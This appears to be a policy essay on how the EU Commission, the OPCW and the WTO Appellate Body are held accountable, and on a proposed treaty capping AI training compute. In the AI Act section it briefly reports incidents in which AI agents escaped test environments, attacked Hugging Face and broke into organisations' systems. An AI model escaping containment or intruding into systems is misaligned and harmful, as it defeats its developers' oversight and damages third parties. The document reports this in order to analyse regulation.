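The Commission's newest powers come from the AI Act, a 2024 law that includes rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office, a department of the Commission, has been able to enforce these rules on the companies that provide the models. If it suspected that a company had not properly checked whether its model could help hackers, the Commission would probably start by requesting documents. The European Commission's *Article 91* page, in an online guide to the Act, shows that each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline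 and the possible fines.

If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can consult a board of member-state representatives and then evaluate the model under *Article 92*. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. If the evaluation raises a serious and well-supported concern, *Article 93* lets the Commission tell the company to reduce the risk. It can also tell a company to restrict a model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it.

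A company that breaks the rules or refuses these demands, intentionally or through negligence, risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of 20 billion euros, the maximum is 600 million. *Article 101* requires the Commission to send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply before imposing a fine. Yassin Kadi had fewer protections when the Security Council sanctioned him.

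The Commission can therefore inspect AI companies and punish them. It can withdraw a model, but companies don't need a licence to release one.

### How far it has used its powers over AI

Incidents at two American companies gave the Commission an early test. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests.

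The Commission sent its first requests in late August. Some concerned safety, outside testing and the monitoring of models already on the market. Others went to more than thirty companies that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission did not name the recipients, as Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) notes.

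In the autumn the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

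In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had so far sent only requests for information and was assessing the replies. Its stronger powers over AI models therefore remain untested.

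The law may not cover these incidents. The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, according to a summary of *New York Times* reporting in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), and lawyers dispute how far it reaches, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Bloomberg's sources suggested that treating the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research could get around the exemption.

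The AI Office is also small. Its safety unit has about forty people, according to the same *New York Times* reporting. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation that the EU employ at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

Citizens may therefore have as much reason to complain that the Commission does too little as that it does too much. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from Commission president Ursula von der Leyen's party, has already criticised the Commission's enforcement as too weak, but President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. If the Commission closes the cases quietly, voters will struggle to tell whether it lacked evidence, lacked staff or wanted to avoid a quarrel with Washington.

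### How Parliament appoints and dismisses the Commission

After each European election, the leaders of the member states nominate a Commission president, who needs the votes of a majority of Parliament's members to be elected. National governments then propose the other commissioners, and parliamentary committees question them. In 2019 Parliament turned down the French, Hungarian and Romanian nominees. The whole Commission also needs Parliament's approval, which Parliament last gave in November 2024 by 370 votes to 282, with 36 abstentions.

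Parliament can later dismiss the Commission by passing a motion of censure. One tenth of the members, currently 72, can table a motion. Passing it requires two thirds of the votes cast and a majority of all members, which is 361 if every seat is filled. A successful motion removes the whole Commission, so Parliament cannot use it against a single commissioner.

Parliament has never passed a censure motion, but in 1999 the threat of one forced the Commission to resign. The EU's auditors had criticised the Commission's financial management for years, and in December 1998 Parliament refused to approve its accounts for 1996. Paul van Buitenen, an auditor inside the Commission, gave members of Parliament a file on suspected fraud, and the Commission suspended him on half pay. A censure motion failed in January by 232 votes to 293, but Parliament obtained an inquiry by independent experts. They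 reported on 15 March, finding among other things that the commissioner Édith Cresson had given her dentist a job for which he was not qualified. All twenty commissioners resigned that night, once it was clear that a second motion would probably pass.

This episode shows the delegation chain working above the level of the state. Parliament had the power to dismiss the Commission, but it needed auditors, a whistleblower and outside investigators to establish the grounds for doing so. Four of the twenty commissioners returned in the next Commission.

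The recent motions have come nowhere near success.

| Vote | Main sponsors | For | Against | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Mostly far-right members | 175 | 360 | 18 |
| October 2025 | Patriots for Europe (far right) | 179 | 378 | 37 |
| October 2025 | The Left | 133 | 383 | 78 |
| January 2026 | Patriots for Europe | 165 | 390 | 10 |

The first result comes from the European Parliament's *MEPs reject motion of censure against the European Commission*, and the two October results come from its *MEPs reject motions of censure against the European Commission*. The July motion mainly accused the Commission of secrecy over its vaccine contracts with Pfizer, according to Polskie Radio's *EU lawmakers reject no-confidence motion against von der Leyen* (2025). *No to no-confidence motion* (Bonini, 2025) reports that 167 members did not vote, and that Socialists, Liberals and Greens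 demanded a change of course after the motion failed. These groups probably thought dismissing the Commission was worse than keeping one they disliked, especially when the motion came from the far right.

Parliament has more practical ways to restrain the Commission. In January 2026 it voted to ask the Court of Justice whether a trade agreement with the South American bloc Mercosur complied with the EU treaties. The request passed by 334 votes to 324, according to the European Parliament's *EU-Mercosur* (2026), and Genovese (2026) called it a significant setback for the Commission. The next day Parliament rejected the fourth censure motion, brought over the same agreement, by a margin of 225 votes.

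The Commission's broad mandate helps Parliament hold it accountable, because Parliament can delay a trade deal or cut a budget without bringing down the whole Commission. A parliament overseeing an inspectorate with only one task would have fewer ways to apply pressure.

### Judges, auditors and the missing text messages

A company that the Commission fines under the AI Act can appeal to the EU courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The courts already use similar powers in competition cases, which sometimes take many years. In 2009 the Commission fined the chipmaker Intel 1.06 billion euros. The lower court annulled the fine in 2022, and the Court of Justice confirmed that judgment in 2024. Intel could survive the wait, but a small AI company ordered to withdraw its only product might not. A company can ask the judges to suspend an order while they hear the case, but they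 can refuse.

Ordinary citizens have much less access. They can normally challenge a Commission decision only if it is addressed to them or concerns them directly and individually. Someone who thinks the Commission should have recalled a dangerous AI model will rarely qualify, because the model endangers everyone else as well.

Other bodies can investigate on the public's behalf but cannot force the Commission to change a decision. The European Court of Auditors, which is not a court, estimated that errors affected 5.6 per cent of EU spending in 2023. Parliament uses the auditors' reports when deciding whether to approve the accounts. The European Ombudsman, whom Parliament elects, investigates complaints of poor administration and recommends remedies.

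In 2021 the *New York Times* reported that von der Leyen had exchanged text messages with Pfizer's chief executive while negotiating a vaccine contract. A Brussels correspondent for a German news site requested the messages under the EU's law on access to documents, and the Commission said it held no such documents. In 2022 the Ombudsman found that the Commission had not asked the president's office to look for the messages. The Ombudsman called this maladministration, but the Commission still did not produce them.

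The *New York Times* then took its own request to the EU's General Court, which annulled the Commission's refusal on 14 May 2025 but could not produce the messages. The judges said that the Commission had to explain credibly why it could not find the messages, rather than simply assert that it did not have them. The Commission had failed to say whether anyone had deleted them or whether the president had changed her phone.

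The case still strengthened the accusation of secrecy behind the July censure motion. But the judgment came four years after the Commission had signed the contract. A transparency law is much less useful when officials do not have to keep the records that people later ask to see.

### The dispute over the democratic deficit

Critics say these controls still leave the EU with a "democratic deficit". The Italian political scientist Giandomenico Majone (1998), in "Europe's 'Democratic Deficit'", argued that more electoral politics would make the EU worse at its main task, regulation. Politicians may weaken a sensible rule because an election is near, so he wanted regulators to be independent, as central banks are. He said they should give reasons for their decisions, publish information and submit to judicial review. But he thought that only elected majorities should take money from one group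 to benefit another.

Moravcsik judges institutions against how real democracies behave. "In Defence of the 'Democratic Deficit'" (2002) applies this test to the EU and concludes that existing controls are enough. The Commission cannot pass major laws by itself, because they need the support of a large majority of national governments and usually of Parliament. Voters can replace their national governments, and they also elect Parliament.

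The political scientists Andreas Follesdal and Simon Hix replied in "Why There Is a Democratic Deficit in the EU" (2006). They accepted that many controls exist but said that voters lack a contest between leaders with rival programmes. National parties use European elections mainly to fight over national politics, so the results are weak evidence of what voters want from the EU. Voters also form their views partly by hearing an opposition explain what it would do differently. Without an opposition, the Commission might happen to do what people want, but they have no reliable way to make it change when they want something else. People who dislike its policies may then turn against the EU itself.

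Parliament's parties have tried to create such a contest. In 2014 most of the main party groups named a candidate for Commission president, and the winning group's candidate, Jean-Claude Juncker, got the job. In 2019 the national leaders nominated von der Leyen, who had not been a candidate. She did run as her group's candidate in 2024, but most voters could support her only by voting for a national party that belonged to the group.

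That election did seem to affect policy. Sieps' *The Centre Is Holding* (2026) studied 5,282 recorded votes between July 2024 and June 2026. It found that von der Leyen's centre-right group, the European People's Party, still worked mostly with the centrist parties, but could now also seek votes from parties to its right. This gave it more bargaining power on the environment, migration and business. Parliament delayed a law against deforestation, for example, and simplified companies' environmental reporting. This is some evidence against Dahl's expectation that elections would seldom change what such an institution does, though several national governments had also moved to the right.

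The same study found no clear division between government and opposition, which supports Follesdal and Hix on another point. Majorities vary from one issue to the next, so a voter who disliked the deforestation delay could not simply vote for the opposition. This may be changing, because in November 2026 the Socialists and the liberal Renew group suspended coalition talks with the European People's Party, according to Euronews' *S&D and Renew suspend coalition talks with the EPP* (2026).

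AI enforcement makes Majone's division between regulation and politics hard to maintain. Judging whether a model can help someone attack a power station takes expertise, which supports his case for insulating regulators from politics. But how much risk Europeans should accept for the sake of a competitive industry, and whether a recall is worth a trade dispute, are political questions. The AI Office is part of the Commission, whose leaders decide such questions without facing an election in which AI is likely to be the main issue. Follesdal and Hix have the stronger argument here, although their remedy could tempt politicians to interfere in individual cases.

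### What turnout and trust can tell us

Turnout in European elections fell from 62 per cent in 1979 to just under 43 per cent in 2014, then recovered to just under 51 per cent in 2019 and 2024. The fall came while Parliament was gaining powers, which seems to support the critics, but the EU also grew from nine countries to twenty-eight in that period, and many of the new members had lower turnout. Turnout also varies widely between countries. In 2024 it was about 89 per cent in Belgium, where voting is compulsory, and 21 per cent in Croatia. American midterm elections also attract roughly half the electorate, and few people conclude that Congress is undemocratic.

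Trust figures look better for the EU. In spring 2025, 52 per cent of respondents to Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, said they tended to trust the EU, compared with a little over a third for their national governments. The Commission runs the survey, so the results call for some caution, although they have often embarrassed it. Trust in the EU fell to about 31 per cent during the debt crisis of the early 2010s, so people's answers partly reflect the economy. Many people may also trust the EU because they rarely notice what it does. People can trust an institution without controlling it, as most hospital patients do, so these figures cannot settle the dispute. But they do suggest that Europeans are more willing to accept the Commission's authority than the phrase "democratic deficit" implies.

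### The five questions

*Who authorised the power?* Parliament approved the AI Act by 523 votes to 46 in 2024, and ministers from the member states then adopted it. The law firm Sorainen reports that the Commission wrote the detailed procedure for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models in July 2026. But the Act requires a committee of national officials to vote on such procedures. The underlying EU treaties have weaker authorisation. French and Dutch voters rejected a proposed EU constitution in 2005, and governments put much of its content into the Lisbon Treaty, which most countries ratified without a referendum.

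The Commission usually publishes its fines and the reasons for them, leaving out business secrets. The public sees far less during an investigation, and may not know which companies the Commission has sent questions to.

Companies and governments can challenge the Commission's decisions in court. The AI Office has opened a complaint tool for the public and a secure channel for whistleblowers (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Since 2 December 2026, individuals have been able to go directly to court to enforce the ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026).

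*Who can reverse a decision?* The Commission can reverse its own decisions, and the EU courts can annul them. Parliament and the governments can also change the law far faster than states can usually amend a treaty. They added the ban on sexual images to a package that the Commission had proposed in November 2025 and that was law by late July 2026. The ban widened the mandate, but the package also delayed part of it by postponing the rules on high-risk AI systems. Parliament cannot start this process alone, because normally only the Commission can propose an EU law.

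Parliament can dismiss the commissioners, but not the permanent staff of the AI Office. The lawmakers who passed the AI Act could repeal it and so withdraw the powers it gives the Commission. Every member government would have to agree to remove the powers that the EU treaties give the Commission, though a single country can escape them by leaving the EU.

None of this gives a vote to the American engineers whose model the Commission might recall, or to customers in Brazil who would lose access if the company withdrew it worldwide. The company can sue in the EU courts, but its foreign users would have to rely on their own governments to object.

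### What a global body would lack

These controls depend on conditions that took a long time to create. A country must be a democracy to join the EU, so voters can remove almost every government that helps appoint and direct the Commission. Even the EU struggles when a member becomes less democratic after joining. Parliament declared in 2022 that Hungary was no longer a full democracy, yet its government kept its vote on EU laws. A global AI institution that excluded authoritarian governments would leave out China, one of the countries it would most need to inspect.

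The EU also has a court that every member must obey, and national judges apply its rulings in ordinary cases. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute between states only if they have accepted its jurisdiction. A new treaty could create a special court, as the Law of the Sea convention did for seabed mining, but persuading China and the United States to let such a court overrule them on AI would be much harder.

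The Commission also has leverage over those who ignore its decisions. It controls funds that member states want, and AI companies want access to a market of 450 million people. A global body would have neither form of leverage unless its members provided the money and closed their own markets to companies that broke the rules. Companies would then also be unable to avoid the rules by moving to another market.

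A new institution could copy some of the EU's controls much more easily than others. Its treaty could require it to hear companies before punishing them, keep records of officials' messages, and open its accounts to independent auditors. These rules would help people discover and correct mistakes, but would not let voters choose who runs the institution. The institution could also start with an assembly of national legislators, as the EU's predecessor did in 1952. European voters first elected that assembly directly in 1979.

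## Two bodies with narrow mandates: chemical weapons and trade disputes

Few governments would give a new global institution an elected parliament, but they might agree to keep its mandate narrow. The usual argument for a narrow mandate is that a body with only one task has less discretion to choose between defensible decisions, and so needs less democratic control.

Two existing institutions are test cases for this argument. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) deals with a single class of weapon, and the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) was set up only to hear appeals in trade disputes. In 2002 the United States persuaded the OPCW's members to dismiss their director, and since 2019 it has kept the Appellate Body from hearing any appeals.

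### Four ways to keep a mandate narrow

A town that worries about its food inspector can narrow the job in four ways. It can limit the subjects he covers, for example to fish. It can limit his powers, so that he can inspect and report but not close a kitchen. It can limit the parties he regulates, for example to restaurants with more than fifty seats. Or it can set a time limit, so that the job ends after five years unless the town council renews it.

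People who call an institution narrow usually mean that it covers few subjects, but it may still have extensive powers within each one. An inspector who checks only fish, for example, may be allowed to open every freezer in town at night, read the accounts and question the cook.

A time limit also gives power to whoever can prevent renewal, as the Security Council's permanent members can with the Ombudsperson's mandate.

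### Inspecting chemical plants

The OPCW, based in The Hague, has carried out the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997. Its 193 members have promised never to make, keep or use chemical weapons. They meet in a Conference, elect a 41-member Executive Council and appoint a Director-General, who runs the inspectorate. Wasil and colleagues note that governments modelled the organisation on the International Atomic Energy Agency but gave it stronger rights of entry.

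Most inspections are routine. Members declare any chemical weapons they hold and the factories that handle certain chemicals, and inspectors check these declarations. A factory may make thiodiglycol, for example, which goes into ballpoint ink but can also become mustard gas. Inspectors compare the quantities on site with the records and look for signs of undeclared production. The convention lists the chemicals and sets the quantities that bring a factory under inspection, so inspectors have fairly little discretion in this work. Inspectors also verified the destruction of every declared stockpile. The United States was the last country to finish destroying its stockpile, in July 2023.

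Any member may demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, declared or not, and the accused government may not refuse. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if thirty-one of its forty-one members vote against it within twelve hours. The accused government may still cover sensitive equipment and negotiate over what the inspectors see.

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection. A government that requested one might have to reveal secret intelligence. If the inspectors found nothing, the accused country would look innocent, and it might also demand an inspection in return. The United States weakened the right further with a 1998 law that lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, although the convention contains no such exception. Since inspectors have never been allowed to use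 this power, the greater risk to the public is not that they will abuse it but that a stockpile will stay hidden because no government wants to request an inspection.

### The removal of José Bustani

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the first Director-General in 1997. In May 2000, a year before his first term ended, the Conference gave him a second four-year term by acclamation. By early 2002 the United States, which paid more than a fifth of the budget, wanted him out. It accused him of managing finances poorly, lacking transparency and destroying staff morale. Bustani later said the real reason was Iraq, which he was encouraging to join the convention. Membership would have let his inspectors into Iraq and might have weakened the case for the 2003 invasion. American officials maintained that the problem was his management.

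In March the United States asked the Executive Council to call for Bustani's resignation. Seventeen members agreed, five opposed and eighteen abstained, but the motion needed two thirds of all the Council's members, or twenty-eight votes. The United States then called for a special session of the Conference, where a two-thirds majority counts only members that vote for or against. On 22 April the Conference dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. The 48 votes were 87 per cent of those counted, but came from slightly less than half of the governments present.

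Bustani took his case to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO), which hears employment disputes for many international institutions. He alleged that the United States had threatened to withhold its contributions if he stayed. The OPCW replied that the dismissal was a political decision and that the tribunal had no authority to review it.

The ILO Administrative Tribunal rejected that defence in *Judgment No. 2232*, delivered in July 2003. The judges called the Conference's stated reasons "extremely vague" and ruled the dismissal unlawful. They said members might be able to dismiss a director early for grave misconduct, but only after a fair hearing before an independent body. They awarded Bustani his lost salary up to May 2005 and 50,000 euros in damages. He had not asked for his job back, so his successor kept it.

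This judgment gives future directors some protection when they publish findings that a powerful government dislikes. It also makes it harder for governments, and the voters behind them, to replace a director who is merely bad at the job. That drawback seems acceptable because directors serve four-year terms. But the tribunal made the dismissal only slightly more expensive, and the OPCW paid the extra amount from a budget that all its members share, so the United States got the result it wanted at little cost.

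Bustani's inspectors dealt only with chemical weapons and could not punish anyone. He still mattered enough for the United States, the organization's largest contributor, to call a special session to remove him.

### The power to name an attacker

Sixteen years passed before another member called a special session, according to Parallel Parliament's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2018), which reproduces a British ministerial statement. This time the members had to decide whether OPCW staff could name those responsible for chemical attacks. DW's *OPCW can now assign blame for chemical attacks* (2018) reports that the staff could previously only confirm whether an attack had taken place.

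The UN Security Council had filled this gap in Syria in 2015 with a joint UN and OPCW investigation, whose mandate needed regular renewal. The investigators blamed Syrian forces for three attacks. On 24 October 2017 Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the renewal. Two days later the investigators also held Syria responsible for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun, and the mandate lapsed soon afterwards. Russian vetoes blocked several attempts to restart such investigations, according to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame*.

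In March 2018 a nerve agent poisoned a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury. Britain and thirty other governments then took the question to the OPCW's Conference, where no member has a veto. Opponents proposed five amendments, and the Conference rejected each by more than three to one, according to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute. On 27 June it adopted the British proposal by 82 votes to 24.

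In the OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018), the members instructed the staff to identify the perpetrators of attacks in Syria that the joint investigation had not reported on. They also let the Director-General, on request, help any member identify who carried out an attack on its territory, and they set no end date.

Russia called the decision an illegitimate extension of the mandate and pointed out that 111 of the 193 members had not voted for it. The legal scholar Alexander Orakhelashvili also thought the decision unlawful. In *The Attribution Decision Adopted by the OPCW's Conference of States Parties* (2020), he argued that inspection concerns whether a government possesses forbidden weapons, while attribution concerns what it did in a particular conflict. Under the convention, the staff must bring unresolved doubts about compliance to the Executive Council,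 but the new decision sent such questions back to the staff. He also asked what would happen if members thought a finding was wrong but could not reach the two-thirds majority needed to say so.

Russia wanted the members to amend the convention instead. An amendment fails if a single member votes against it, so Syria could have stopped the OPCW from investigating who was responsible for attacks in Syria.

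Supporters of the decision could point to broad provisions that let the Conference decide any matter within the convention's scope and delegate tasks to the staff. Orakhelashvili quotes both provisions, and they weaken his case. The United States added that the OPCW had already helped with this work in the joint investigation. Supporters could also argue that a ban on using chemical weapons deters few people if nobody is responsible for identifying violators.

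The decision was probably lawful, but it expanded the mandate. The subject was still chemical weapons, but the staff gained a power that national parliaments had not clearly approved when they ratified the convention. Using that power requires much more judgment than checking stocks of thiodiglycol. To work out who dropped a chlorine cylinder, investigators have to weigh flight records, weather and witness accounts. They can get this wrong, and the accused government has no automatic right of appeal to an independent court.

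In April 2020 the new investigators used their power to name attackers, blaming the Syrian air force for three attacks in 2017. That finding led the Conference to suspend Syria's right to vote a year later, by 87 votes to 15.

### Why trade rulings bound governments

The WTO's 166 members have promised to limit their tariffs and, with some exceptions, not to discriminate against one another. If one member thinks another has broken the rules and talks between them fail, a panel of experts hears the complaint. From 1995, either side could appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body. Its seven judges served four-year terms, which members could renew once, and three judges heard each appeal.

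Under the earlier trade system, a losing government could block the ruling against it. Under the WTO, a ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it, a rule known as negative consensus. If the loser does not comply, the winner can get permission to raise tariffs on the loser's goods.

A dispute over meat labels shows how much pressure this could put on an elected legislature. A 2008 American law required shops to label beef and pork with the countries where the animal was born, raised and slaughtered. Canada and Mexico complained that the rule discriminated against their livestock, because meat companies found it cheaper to use only American animals than to keep records for both American and foreign ones. The Appellate Body ruled against the United States in 2012 and again in May 2015. In December 2015 WTO arbitrators allowed Canada and Mexico to take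 retaliatory trade measures worth about a billion dollars a year, and within two weeks Congress repealed the requirement for beef and pork.

The Appellate Body covered only trade, but food labels, health rules and taxes can all affect imports. Its rulings therefore significantly constrained laws that voters think of as domestic. They had less effect on powerful countries when the country that won was small. Antigua won a case in 2005 over American restrictions on online gambling, then spent well over a decade trying to get the United States to comply. It buys so little from the United States that its tariffs could do no serious harm.

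### The complaint that the judges made law

The American government accuses the Appellate Body of creating obligations that members never accepted. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) says in *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026) that limits on the judges ensure that the country does not become subject to rules "that the U.S. Congress has not approved." In *U.S. Statement at the Meeting of the WTO Dispute Settlement Body* (2018), USTR had complained about findings that judges did not need to settle a case. American officials also objected that the judges treated their own past rulings as precedent, missed the ninety-day deadline for appeals and let colleagues whose terms had ended finish their cases.

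The fiercest dispute was over a calculation called zeroing. Governments may charge extra duties on goods that are dumped, meaning sold abroad for less than at home. Suppose a steel company charges 100 dollars a tonne at home and exports two tonnes, one for 90 dollars and one for 110. The average export price is 100, so there is no dumping overall. American officials counted the cheap tonne as 10 dollars of dumping and the expensive one as zero, instead of letting it cancel out the first. That gave them 10 dollars of dumping on exports worth 200, enough to justify a duty of 5 per cent.

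The Appellate Body repeatedly ruled against zeroing. The United States replied that the treaty did not forbid the practice, because negotiators had tried and failed to agree on a ban. It also cited a clause requiring judges to accept a national authority's decision if it rests on one of several permissible readings of the treaty.

Defenders of the rulings answer that the treaty requires a "fair comparison" between prices, and that ignoring the expensive tonne is unfair. The judges also had to decide the cases before them, even when negotiators had left the text vague because they could not agree. Because the judges followed earlier rulings, Japan and Brazil could expect the same answer to the same question. The judges did not consistently favour America's opponents either. According to a 2018 White House report, the United States had won 85.7 per cent of the cases it brought, slightly above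 the global average of 84.4 per cent.

The American complaint is strongest on zeroing, because the treaty expressly required respect for national interpretations. It is weaker as a general charge, since any court that applies vague rules will sometimes settle questions those rules leave open. When a national court does this, parliament can usually override an unwelcome interpretation by passing a new law.

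WTO members have a similar remedy, though they have never used it. A three-quarters majority can adopt a binding interpretation of a trade agreement, which would guide later cases. This would have been little use to the United States on zeroing, because many other members had won cases against the practice or welcomed the rulings.

### Blocking the judges' appointments

A single government could block a judge's appointment, though not a ruling, because members appointed judges by ordinary consensus. In 2016 the Obama administration refused a second term to Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean judge, because it objected to rulings he had taken part in. From 2017 the Trump administration blocked every vacancy from being filled. Two of the last three judges finished their terms on 10 December 2019, and the remaining judge could not hear new appeals alone. President Biden did not lift the block, as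 the legal scholar Robert Howse notes in *Unappealable but not Unappealing*.

A government that loses before a panel can now appeal to the empty Appellate Body, and the ruling does not take effect while the appeal is pending. Trade lawyers call this appealing into the void. Members had done it 25 times by September 2026, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). The United States did so at a meeting in February 2026, after losing a case over its clean energy tax credits, and at the same meeting blocked the appointment of judges for the 95th time (Kanth, 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*).

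The WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, calls it a myth that the dispute system no longer works. Members had filed 55 new cases since the Appellate Body stopped functioning, according to The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026), and many losing governments choose not to appeal. But that is about eight cases a year over almost seven years, down from roughly twenty-four a year before. Simon Lester, in *Ending the WTO Dispute Settlement Crisis*, described enforcement through complaints as extremely difficult. Both are partly right, because the system still helps governments that want to settle but cannot compel one that refuses.

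Some members have built a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, which began in 2020 and sends appeals between its participants to three arbitrators from a pool of ten. Its rules require them to decide only what the dispute requires and to finish within ninety days, which meets two of the American complaints. Cambodia's entry brought it to 62 WTO members, covering 60.4 per cent of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme*. Participants include China, Japan, Brazil and the EU, but not the United States.

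On 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, asked for the 102nd time to begin filling the vacancies on the Appellate Body. The United States refused again and repeated that it had identified 56 examples of judges exceeding their authority between 2000 and 2019, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). At the same meeting, Brazil asked for a panel on new American duties of 25 per cent on most of its goods. The United States objected, but an objection normally delays a panel only until the second request. If Brazil wins, the United States can block the ruling by appealing, because there are no judges to hear the appeal.

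Members have discussed reform since 2022 without agreeing on what needs reforming. They missed their 2024 deadline for repairing the dispute system, and a ministerial conference in Cameroon in March 2026 produced no meaningful outcome on reform, according to the Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026). In recent talks, members have considered making panel rulings final. That would end appeals into the void but leave nobody to correct a panel's mistakes.

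American voters have some reason to see the block as democratic control, since presidents of both parties have used or kept it and Congress could have pressed them to stop. The voters of the 132 other members have lost a court that their governments want back, and voting those governments out will not get judges appointed in Geneva.

### What narrowness did in each case

The five questions have different answers for the two bodies, although both cover few subjects.

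| Question | OPCW | Appellate Body, before 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorised the power? | States that joined the convention, and 82 of them for naming attackers | States that joined the WTO |
| Who can see its use? | Anyone can read reports on attacks, but routine inspections are confidential | Anyone could read the rulings, but most hearings were closed |
| Who can challenge a decision? | The accused government, before the other members | Nobody, because no higher court existed |
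| Who can reverse it? | Two thirds of the members that vote | All members together, or three quarters of them for future cases |
| Who can remove the officials, or withdraw the power? | The Conference can refuse a director a second term or cut the budget | Any one member could block a judge's appointment |

Confining a body to one subject limited its discretion only where the members had also written precise rules. OPCW inspectors have little room for judgment at an ink supplier because the convention lists chemicals and quantities. Investigators trying to identify who carried out an attack have much more, although they work under the same convention. The Appellate Body only decided appeals, but vague phrases such as "fair comparison" gave its judges a great deal of discretion.

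Neither body took on a new subject, but a majority of the OPCW's voting members gave its staff a new power. On the American account, the Appellate Body also expanded its powers, one ruling at a time and without any vote. Citizens can follow expansion by vote more easily, because they can find out how their government voted and criticise it. When a court gradually extends a rule, there may be no particular day on which a parliament could have objected.

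OPCW members can restrain the organization's staff without stopping inspections, which continued after Bustani's dismissal. They usually need a coalition to do so, though a large contributor can build one. WTO members could overrule the judges only with majorities they never assembled. A dissatisfied government acting alone could only block appointments. When Washington blocked one judge, it put pressure on the others to please it. Its block on all appointments ended the court's work but did not change any of the rulings it disliked.

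The interim arrangement avoids that veto by covering only governments that have agreed to join. It therefore cannot hear Brazil's complaint against the United States, which has not joined.

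## Proposed bodies that would inspect AI development

Proposals for inspecting AI development tend to measure compute because nobody can list dangerous AI models the way the Chemical Weapons Convention lists chemicals. Even developers cannot reliably predict what a model will be able to do before they train it.

One of the most detailed proposals comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles to halt progress towards superintelligence, defined as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The draft goes far beyond the Call for Control of September 2026, which sets no limits.

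The drafters accept that governments lack the political will to sign the draft treaty today. In another version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, they describe themselves as "not well-versed in international law". The text is still a useful test because it specifies the powers, votes and numbers that a vaguer proposal could leave for later.

### What the draft would forbid

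The main limits apply to the total compute that a developer uses to train a model.

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, for further training of an existing model | Banned, with the same exceptions |

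The ban starts below the amount of compute used to train many existing models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Companies could keep running these models but could not train new ones on the same scale.

A second set of rules covers AI chips. Anyone with more computing capacity than sixteen H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, would have to keep it in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. The drafters chose this number to fit the training limits. Sixteen chips would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP but two years to reach 10²⁴, so breaking the limits with a small hidden cluster would be slow.

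The draft also restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread across many sites, and more efficient AI chips. Officials would classify some of this research as controlled and monitor it. They would classify some as prohibited, and nobody could fund, teach or publish it. Scientists could still work on particular applications, such as drug discovery.

### Two governments in charge

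An Executive Council would run the system, with only the United States and China as members at first. It would appoint the Director-General of a Coalition Technical Body, which would coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits. Other countries could join the treaty, attend a review conference every three years and take part in the Council's discussions if invited, but they would have no vote. Only Council members would fund the regular budget.

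The Council would decide by consensus. Suppose India suspects the United States of hiding a data centre. The United States must acknowledge India's complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If India is not satisfied, it can ask the Council for a challenge inspection, which would give inspectors access within 24 hours. But the United States sits on the Council and can refuse its consent. Scher and colleagues took the idea of challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, where only a large majority of the Executive Council can stop one, but their version lets a single member do so. The consensus rule would apparently also let either government block a finding that it had broken the treaty.

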